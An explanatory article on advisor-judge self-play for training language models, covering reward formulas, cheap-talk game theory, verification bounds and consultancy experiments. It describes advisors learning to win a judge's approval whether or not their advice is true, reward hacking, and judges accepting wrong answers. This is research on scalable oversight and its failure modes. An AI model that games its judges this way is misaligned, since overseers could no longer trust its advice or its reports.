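# Advisor-judge self-play for training aligned language model behaviour

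## What is advisor-judge self-play, and why would anyone train with it?

Advisor-judge self-play is a way to train language models. One model, the advisor, submits an answer, an argument or a recommendation, and a second model, the judge, decides whether to accept it. That decision determines the reward, the number that training pushes the advisor to increase. The judge can be a different model or a copy of the advisor. When two advisors compete, they are usually copies of each other, which is why the method is called "self-play". Its purpose is to provide a training signal on questions for which nobody has an answer key.

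In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), a judge might have to decide why the family in a short story is travelling together. The two possible answers are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, or that they hope to make money. The advisor has the text of the story, but the judge sees only the passages quoted to it. The advisor argues for the missionary answer by quoting Reba, a character who looks forward to a good-sized community and plenty of babies. It says this is what colonists do. A second copy of the same model argues for the money answer and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars his relatives hope to get when he dies. After one more speech from each side, the judge picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

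Suppose the judge gives the missionaries answer a probability of 80%. The advisor's speech then gets a reward of about 0.8 and the opponent's about 0.2. The training step compares two speeches written for the same side of the same question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rewarded speech more likely. It doesn't use the true reason the family was travelling.

### From human feedback to machine judges

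Most of this method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned raw language models into usable assistants. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, developers first convert people's preferences between answers into a numerical reward function, then adjust the model to make high-reward answers more probable. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question rather than scoring each one, because people's scores are too inconsistent to train on, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. A separate language model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.

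The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(y;x) - r(y';x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses, $r$ is the score of a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer $y$. A lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model, seen as a rule for producing outputs from inputs) that maximises

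$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y;x)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that training started with, and $\eta$ sets how much drift the penalty allows. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a machine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* for methods in which a "preference oracle", typically a language model, labels the outputs of the model being trained. A language model that evaluates other models' outputs is called an LLM judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes such judges as widely used but subject to systematic biases, which is why some researchers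 now train models specifically for judging.

A judge that supplies rewards must tell responses apart as well as be right on average. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each query and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, even if the score is defensible. The study therefore counts ties as well as errors. It also uses separate judges for training and evaluation. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, supplies the reward, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the trained model.

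### Tasks without an answer key

Many tasks need no judge because a computer can check the result, for example by running a program against its tests or comparing a sum with the known answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, since anyone can say whether a picture contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement about them is also systematically flawed. The paper's examples come from alignment research, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how a model will behave once deployed. A developer can't safely settle that by deploying the model and waiting to see whether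 it causes harm.

Another, larger and more ordinary class of tasks has something like a right answer, but checking it takes an expert or a lot of time. Arnesen and colleagues mention a graduate-level physics problem, a literature review and a timing bug in code. In all these cases the reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

There are two motives for training with a model as the judge. One is cost, since a model can deliver a million verdicts for less than a panel of annotators would charge. The other is the hope that a well-designed exchange will let a judge rule correctly on questions it could not have worked out alone. Methods with this second aim are called scalable oversight, meaning ways for a weaker supervisor to supervise a stronger model reliably. Replacing a human judge with a model lowers the cost, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate unless the exchange itself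 makes judging easier, because a judge that can't tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one will reward both.

Bowkis and colleagues argue from this second motive that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks, so training directly on approval is not enough. In their view, developers can either train on easier tasks and hope that the behaviour carries over, or improve the reward signal through scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight protocols suffice for alignment research, because these lack a good way to combine many pieces of evidence that share the same possible flaws. Alignment research is a very demanding use, though, and their objection leaves open whether a judge's verdict can be a good enough reward for a single answer to a single question, which most experiments so far have tried to find out.

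### Where the names come from

Psychologists who study decisions use "judge" and "advisor" as paired terms. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one person advises and another decides. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they felt that existing research had no place for advice because studies of groups assumed equal partners and studies of individuals left out the other person.

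In the typical experiment the judge makes an estimate, say of the distance between two cities, then sees the advisor's estimate and may revise. Psychologists measure the effect as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A judge who first estimates a distance at 400 km, is advised that it is 600 km and settles on 460 km has moved 30% of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice that experimenters described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was described as high in quality. Moving halfway is usually better when the two estimates are independent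 and the advice is well meant, so human judges generally give advice too little weight.

Language models appear to lean the other way. When Arnesen and colleagues let an off-the-shelf GPT-4 Turbo judge a lone advisor, it sided with the advisor 72% of the time, although the advisor was defending the correct answer in only half the cases. They retrained the judge on human verdicts partly for this reason. (The two measures are not the same, so this is a contrast in direction and no more.)

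The psychology is less informative about how the advisor and judge adapt to each other. Treffenstädt points out that in many of these studies the advisor is a series of computer-generated numbers, or estimates left over from an earlier experiment, and so cannot react to the judge. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to AI advisors but reviews only cases where a human decides. In training, by contrast, the advisor changes in response to the judge's verdicts, and in many set-ups the judge cannot adapt.

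"Advisor-judge self-play" is a description, and there does not seem to be a single published method with that exact name. Related work appears under other names. The setup is called *consultancy* when one advisor argues to a judge without an opponent, and *debate* when two advisors argue opposing sides. When one model fills both roles, papers use the terms *self-rewarding* or *self-judgment*. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) describes SELF-JUDGE, which trains a single model both to write responses and to choose between pairs of them. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses *challenger*, *solver* and *judge*, where the challenger sets the tasks and the solver is the advisor.

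Searching for "advisor models" turns up a different technique, in which no judge rules on the advice. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), the advisor is a model trained to coach another model that the developers can use but not retrain. On software tasks, its advice cut the average number of steps that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash needed from 19.1 to 14.4, with the success rate unchanged at 61.2%.

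### Self-play, with and without a judge

Self-play is training in which a model's partner or opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. TD-Gammon, an IBM program of the early 1990s, learned backgammon this way, and DeepMind's AlphaZero did the same in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay instructive and nobody has to supply examples of good play. Self-play works in these games because the rules determine who won, and a player can't change the result by persuasion.

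Language has no such rules for most purposes, and the methods differ in what they use instead of a final score. For programming and mathematics, Chu and colleagues describe one system, Absolute Zero, that sets itself coding tasks and runs the code to check its solutions, and another, R-Zero, that treats the most common answer among many attempts as correct. Neither approach works for open-ended writing or advice, so a judge evaluates the responses instead.

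Two well-known methods with "self-play" in their names do without the exchange between advisor and judge. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) starts from a collection of prompts with responses written by people or by some other expert source. In each round the previous version of the model, $\pi^k$, answers the same prompts, and training maximises an objective that Li and colleagues give as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^k(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi^k(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

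where $y$ is the expert's response, $y'$ is the old model's, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is any function that never decreases. In words, the new model should raise the probability of the expert's text, and lower that of its predecessor's, relative to what the predecessor would have assigned. The model learns to tell its own output from the human kind, and gets closer to the human kind as it does so. The "reward" is therefore resemblance to the collection. Li and colleagues class this as imitation, and they point to a weakness: for some prompts the model's response is already as good as the expert's or better, and the method still marks it as the loser.

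SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), the method of Wu and colleagues, is closer to the border. Its starting point is that preferences can run in circles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their taste, and the Bradley-Terry model fails. SPPO drops the scores and sets up a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce the response that the other's response loses to:

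$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \quad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses no rival policy can beat more than half the time on average. To approach it, the model plays against its previous version in each round, and PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates how likely each response is to win. Training this way on 60,000 prompts, with no human-written responses, raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points, to 28.53%, after correcting for answer length.

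One could fairly call PairRM a judge, but SPPO treats the preferences as fixed, like the rules of chess, and searches for the policy that does best under them. With advisor-judge training, researchers also have to check whether the judge's verdicts are correct, and whether an advisor that learns to win them is learning anything else useful.

### Three choices that separate the methods

A judge with only one advisor must find the flaws in its argument unaided, which Arnesen and colleagues treat as a simplified version of the oversight in RLHF. If there are two advisors, each has a motive to point out the other's mistakes. Some evidence from human judges suggests that more advice doesn't always help, however. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to classify film reviews as positive or negative after showing them an AI recommendation. Always adding a second opinion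 made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, with no significant change in overall accuracy. Those second opinions were verdicts without arguments, so the experiment is weak evidence about advisors that can answer each other.

The judge can be frozen, with its weights fixed while the advisor trains, or co-trained, with its own updates during the same training. A frozen judge is simple and consistent across rounds. Chu and colleagues argue that it also limits how far the advisor can improve, because once the advisor's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect, the reward no longer separates them and learning stops. Co-training might remove this limit, but they acknowledge that it looks circular, because it isn't obvious where new information about quality would enter a closed loop. In their own system, the judge stays fixed while the other two roles train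 and is updated between rounds. That update uses preference pairs ranked by how the loop produced each response, so the judge never learns from its own scores.

Ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the judge, can be used in the reward, only in the evaluation, or not at all. A method's name doesn't always make clear which. J-Zero's full title describes self-evolution "from Zero Data", and its loop does generate its own tasks and comparisons, but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that already encodes preferences. Arnesen and colleagues had an answer key for every question. They used it to assign one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and later to measure how often the judge was right, but they kept it out of the debaters' reward. This let them check whether winning and being right went together. Without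 an answer key, researchers can measure the win rate but not the judge's accuracy.

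## How does an exchange between advisor and judge become a reward?

With one advisor and a frozen judge, each round of training has five steps:

1. The training program draws a question $x$ from a collection.
2. The advisor writes several pieces of advice on it, $m_1, \dots, m_G$. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The judge reads each piece separately and gives $p_i$, the probability that it accepts $m_i$.
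4. The program turns $p_i$ into a reward $r_i$, sometimes with deductions for length or bad formatting.
5. An update to the weights makes the better-rewarded advice more likely and the rest less likely.

The third step is hard because language models are poor at stating their own confidence. When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for a percentage, its answers were overconfident, which made it harder to distinguish a strong case from a passable one. Even after retraining the judge on human verdicts, they ignored the percentage it wrote and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next word, which tracked its accuracy better.

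A simpler method is to have the judge vote several times. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and had a smaller Gemini model judge each solution eight times. The reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, so six acceptances gave 0.75. This average is still noisy, because if the judge's true acceptance rate is 75%, eight votes will typically miss it by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also reduced the reward when a critique or rebuttal ran over its word limit, and replaced the whole reward with −1 when the model failed to set out its private reasoning in the required format.

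### From reward to update

In its simplest form, the update under GRPO, the group-based algorithm, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \xi}$$

$\theta$ stands for the advisor's weights, $\alpha$ for the size of the step and $\pi_\theta(m_i \mid x)$ for the probability that the advisor writes $m_i$ in reply to $x$. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights that raises this probability fastest. The advantage, $A_i$, sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. It measures how much better or worse $m_i$ scored than its group, in units of the group's spread. The tiny constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero.

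Suppose the judge accepts four pieces of advice with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Raising every probability by 0.1 would leave the advantages unchanged, so a uniformly lenient judge does no harm here, but a judge that is lenient towards one style of advice does.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. So when all four pieces of advice are wrong, the update still reinforces the two that the judge found more acceptable, and these may have nothing better in common than a confident tone. GRPO also typically applies one advantage to every word of a response, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes, so when winning advice contains a sound argument and an invented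 fact, the update reinforces both.

In practice, developers take several small steps on the same batch of advice and need to stop any one step from going too far. The version that *CasePlay* (2026) gives maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(m_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(m_i \mid x)}$$

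where $\rho_i$ is the advice's probability now divided by its probability when the advisor wrote it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good piece of advice stops earning credit once it has become 20% more likely. Most versions add the penalty on drift from the starting model as well.

Arnesen and colleagues used preference pairs instead. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked better, without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO records only which of the two won. Their version turns the two rewards into a target probability and trains the model to match it:

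$$P(m_0 \succ m_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma r(m_0) - \gamma r(m_1)\big)$$

$$P_\theta(m_0 \succ m_1) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_1 \mid x)}\right)$$

The first line is the target, and the second is the model's current preference, measured by how much more likely each speech is under the model than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the scale, and training minimises the cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch) between the two. If $\gamma$ were 5, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a target of 73%, and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 95%, whereas ordinary DPO would treat both pairs simply as wins for the higher-reward speech.

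Because the judge rules only at the end of a debate, Arnesen and colleagues estimated the reward for each speech by playing the debate out. Besides the judge's plain confidence, they tried its logarithm and its log-odds as rewards. Models trained on these two alternatives beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of contests, respectively, but won only 41% and 42% against the model trained on plain confidence.

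### Who gets which reward

| Role | Reward | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone advisor | $p$ | 0.8 |
| Two opposing advisors | $p$ and $1-p$ | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Judge, scored against a known answer $y$ | $-(p-y)^2$ | −0.04 if the advice is right, −0.64 if it is wrong |

With two opponents, the rewards always add up to 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. In the last row, $y$ is 1 when the advice is correct and 0 otherwise. Squaring the error gives the judge a reason to report its real degree of belief. If the judge correctly believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, it loses 0.21 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

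Only the judge's reward includes the ground truth $y$, so an advisor's reward depends on the truth only to the extent that the judge's verdicts do. The judge-truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, and it grows when acceptance rises but correctness does not. How accurate the verdicts can be depends partly on what the judge can learn from the advice.

### Why advice can carry little information

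In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from an informed speaker with slightly different interests when the listener can't check what the speaker says and the message itself doesn't affect either one's payoff. Economists call such communication cheap talk.

Suppose a roofer inspects a roof and tells the owner what share of it needs replacing. The true share $\omega$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The owner is the judge and chooses a share $a$ to replace. The owner's payoff is $-(a-\omega)^2$, which is highest when $a=\omega$. The roofer is the advisor, whose payoff is $-(a-\omega-b)^2$, and wants the owner to replace $b$ more than the roof needs.

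With $b = 0.1$, a roofer whose exact figures were believed would report 0.5 for a roof that needs 0.4 replaced. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the roofer would then have a reason to report 0.6. Honest exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium, but vaguer ones can. Suppose the roofer can say only "a little" or "a lot", with the dividing line at 0.3. An owner who hears "a little" knows that the share is below 0.3 and replaces the midpoint, 0.15. An owner who hears "a lot" replaces 0.65. A roofer who finds exactly 0.3 would like to replace 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The roofer prefers 0.15 when there is less damage than this and 0.65 when there is more, and so has no reason to lie about the category. This is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

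The same balance at every dividing line makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. At $b = 0.1$ the intervals grow by 0.4, and lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the range exactly. Three intervals would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which doesn't fit, so two messages are the most that the roofer can credibly use. The owner's expected loss is

$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031$$

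compared with $1/12 \approx 0.083$ for an owner who gets no advice and always replaces half. The typical error falls from about 29 percentage points to about 18. The roofer suffers from the vagueness too, with an expected loss of 0.041, when a binding promise to tell the truth would have cost only 0.01. A bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven messages. From 0.25 upwards there is room for only one, and the owner may as well not listen.

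An advisor whose only reward is $p$ shares fewer interests with its judge than the roofer does with the owner. The roofer at least prefers a small repair to a large one when the damage is small, whereas $p$ is highest when the judge fully accepts the advice, whether or not it is true. A judge that took this into account could learn nothing from claims it couldn't check. Real judges seldom reason that carefully, and a frozen judge doesn't adapt to the advisor's strategy at all. The more likely problem in training is that the judge keeps believing the advisor after its advice has changed.

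### Language models in the roofer's position

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran this game with eight language models as the advisor. Each model saw the state, the bias and its own payoff rule, and wrote one short message. They used three prompts: a neutral prompt that only described the game, a payoff-maximising prompt with an instruction to pursue the model's own payoff, and an honesty prompt with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. They used 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt. The judge was a statistical procedure they fitted to each model's messages, so it already accounted for how that model tended to exaggerate.

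The table compares how much information the messages revealed with the most the theory allows in equilibrium. A score of 0 means the message gives no information about the state, and 1 means it identifies which of twenty equal slices contains the state.

| Bias $b$ | Messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
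| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages. The models revealed far more than a strategic advisor would. They mostly stated the true figure plus their own bias, so a state of 0.40 with a bias of 0.12 was reported as 0.52. The fitted judge could subtract this constant bias and recover the true figure, so the exaggeration gained the advisor nothing. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made a negligible difference.

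This shouldn't be taken for honesty, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the four older models almost never did. Using intervals then raised the advisor's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because full disclosure is the better policy against a judge that has already learned to correct for exaggeration. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do where vagueness would lower the advisor's loss. It is also unclear how much of the models' use of intervals came from calculation. When given an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named an interval from the true equilibrium, which it did in 9% to 35% of messages.

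The study also shows how an automated judge can misread messages. Its first decoder treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 appear to divide the range in two. In fact, 80% of the model's messages at the lowest bias named one of the seven correct intervals. No check within the analysis caught the error. Hasani Balyani and colleagues confirmed the corrected result by scoring the raw text.

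None of the eight models had trained on the game's payoffs, so the results describe an advisor before training. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), whom Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, simulated reinforcement-learning agents that did learn by playing the game, and found that the agents' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. This is weak evidence about language models, but it does concern the effect of training in the game.

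### When the judge can check

The roofer's position changes if the owner can climb a ladder and look at a few tiles. Lies now carry a risk. If each independent check catches a false claim 30% of the time, the claim survives one check with probability 0.7 and five checks with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Computer scientists study this arrangement as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and accepts only what stands up to the questions. (Complexity results on debate extend the idea to two opposing provers.)

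*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines what verification requires when the verifier is a person who tires and makes mistakes. In its running example, an organiser checks a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each properly executed check finds a fault with probability at least $1/J$, however fluently the model defends the schedule.

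A check counts as evidence only if such a figure exists, and it has to hold for any strategy the advisor might adopt, after any conversation so far. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and $c$ the lowest probability that the judge executes the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes in practice is then at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

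If $q = 0.7$ and the judge carries out nine checks in ten correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.73, and a false claim may survive five checks 21% of the time instead of 17%. The judge starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after each passed check. It rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it when the score reaches $1/\delta$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, even if the advisor adapts its answers during the exchange. To keep that probability below 5%, the judge in this example needs ten passed checks.

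This caution also leads the judge to reject some true claims. An honest advisor must give a usable answer in every round and the judge must handle every check correctly, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product of those probabilities over all the rounds. With a faultless advisor and a judge who is right 90% of the time, that chance is only 35% after ten checks. Adding checks catches more false claims but rejects more true ones, and sometimes no number of checks meets the targets for both errors. In one illustration from Zhang and colleagues, with a more reliable judge and stronger checks, any length from two to eleven rounds meets both targets. With a schedule of 100 requirements, a judge who is right 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, which would leave almost no guaranteed chance of accepting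 a true one.

Splitting a task into small checks helps only if the checks are much easier than the full task. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two matrices in full with one who runs five quick randomised tests of a proposed product. A correct full calculation would settle the question, but under their assumptions a tired person gets it wrong about 6% of the time. A person running the five tests has about a 3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a right one. If the assumed mental load of the full calculation is halved, it also meets the targets for both rates.

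The advisor can steer the judge's follow-up questions, so they can't be relied on by themselves to catch false claims. The judge can still ask them, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. If half the rounds are random checks, and those checks catch 30% of false claims, each round catches at least 15% on average.

Zhang and colleagues write about people who review the answers of a finished model, but training also needs their kind of guarantee, a bound that holds against every advisor strategy. Training changes the advice, so a judge's average accuracy on past advice may not hold, while the bound still holds after the advisor has improved at winning. With five checks, the 90% judge accepts a true claim from a faultless advisor at least 59% of the time and a false claim at most 21% of the time, so the reward favours truth wherever the advisor can find it.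 Such a bound is hard to obtain, because much advice can't be broken into a complete list of checkable requirements, and nobody has a worst-case figure for how often a language model can be persuaded to misread a check.

The same paper's simulations show what happens without a scoring rule, when one language model questions another freely. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the advisor and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the judge, answers that the judge accepted without revision were correct 93.5% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51.1% for the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones. The difference could be chance, but either way a reward based on those verdicts would have been useless or would have favoured wrong answers. A stronger pair did better on the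 same questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones.

### One set of weights for two roles

When a single model plays both sides, a prompt tells it which role it has. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, write the update for two opponents with shared weights. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_k} (R_k - v_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_t \mid s_t, k)\right]$$

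where $k$ is the role, $T_k$ the turns that role took, $s_t$ the state of the exchange at turn $t$, $R_k$ the role's final reward and $v_k$ a running average of what that role usually earns. Both roles' gradients act on the same $\theta$. One copy of the weights takes up less memory than two. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) adds a claim that skill carries over between the roles: in its system, practice at solving optimisation problems should also help the model to set valid ones.

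The separate averages $v_k$ matter because the roles are rarely equal. Suppose the first speaker wins 70% of the time, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its average reward is +0.4 and its opponent's is −0.4. With a common baseline of zero, training reinforces most of what the first speaker writes and discourages most of what the second writes, regardless of quality. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) calls the resulting gradients biased. Strictly, a fixed baseline leaves the gradient correct on average and only makes it noisier, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the problem. The noise can still ruin training. Liu and colleagues trained models on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, where the rules decide the winner. Without separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and produced empty thoughts before each move. *Chasing Moving Targets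 with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), in which one model plays both attacker and defender, also found it critical to normalise each role's advantages separately.

A careless implementation can cancel the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a zero-sum game in which the program scores the same text once in each role and puts both scores in one group. The text then gets an advantage of $r/\sigma$ in one role and $-r/\sigma$ in the other, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, so the two contributions always sum to zero. Putting each role's scores in a separate group avoids this.

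Kenton and colleagues trained the writer of a solution and its critic on the same weights. For each batch, their program picks a turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and samples several versions of that turn, so it only compares texts from the same role. About half of each batch trains the writer and half trains the critic. To keep training stable, they cut the learning rate to a quarter of the rate used for an advisor trained alone, and training took longer to reach its best results. They also say the two roles may interfere with each other. Separate weights would avoid this but need twice the memory.

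Other systems differ in when they apply the two updates. *CasePlay* keeps two models and trains each for many steps while the other stays frozen. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* alternates between roles on one set of weights. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) adds the two roles' losses together and takes one step. Its penalty on drift is also meant to prevent the role that sets the tasks from defeating the other role by producing meaningless text.

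Sharing weights between the advisor and the judge creates a different problem, because every update meant for the advisor also changes the judge's verdicts, even when nobody is training the judge. The reward can then rise because the advice improved or because the judge became more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the reward alone. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues all gave the judge its own weights. A copy of the model saved before training can also serve as a frozen judge, but this requires running a second model.

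## What does a single advisor learn from approval, and what from results?

When an advisor has nobody to contradict it, training can reward it either for the judge's approval on reading the advice or for the result after somebody has acted on the advice. Approval takes little effort to obtain and works for any question. A result takes more effort, because somebody has to act on the advice, or simulate doing so, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as success.

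### Assigned and open consultancy

Papers on a single advisor use "consultancy" for two arrangements. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the advisor which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. In open consultancy, the advisor chooses which answer to defend.

If an advisor gets 75% of questions right when it answers freely, a judge that always agrees with it scores 75% under open consultancy but 50% under assigned consultancy. A new oversight method that brings judges to 70% would therefore beat assigned consultancy by 20 points but trail open consultancy by 5. Assigned consultancy is still useful because it gives experimenters as many wrong cases as right ones to study. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the experiments in which debate beat consultancy used the assigned kind. They knew of no public test in which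 any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the advisor.

The two arrangements reward different skills in training. Suppose the judge accepts the best case for the right answer with probability 0.8 and the best case for the wrong answer with probability 0.7. An assigned advisor spends half its training learning to argue better for the wrong answer. An open advisor learns to defend the right answer, because the judge is more likely to accept it. On another question, the judge may accept the best case for the wrong answer with probability 0.75 and the best case for the right answer with probability 0.6, and there the open advisor learns to defend the wrong answer. Open consultancy therefore rewards defending the right answer only when the judge is already more likely to accept that answer than the wrong one.

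Roger (2024), who introduced the term "open consultancy", had this kind of training in mind, with the judge's stated probability as the reward. Recchia and colleagues do not train the advisor, but agree that a trained one would be a stronger baseline.

### People checking an AI consultant

In one of their two experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each person first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and its argument. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right 75% of the time.

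People who followed this procedure averaged 74%, about what they would have scored without doing any research if they had copied the model's answers. Half of the participants also had a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and they averaged 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of these suggestions would guide a non-expert productively. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answer also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people who had the advisor, although we can't conclude much about why from such a small group.

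The most important result for training is that online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one claim in the argument may have counted it as support for the conclusion.

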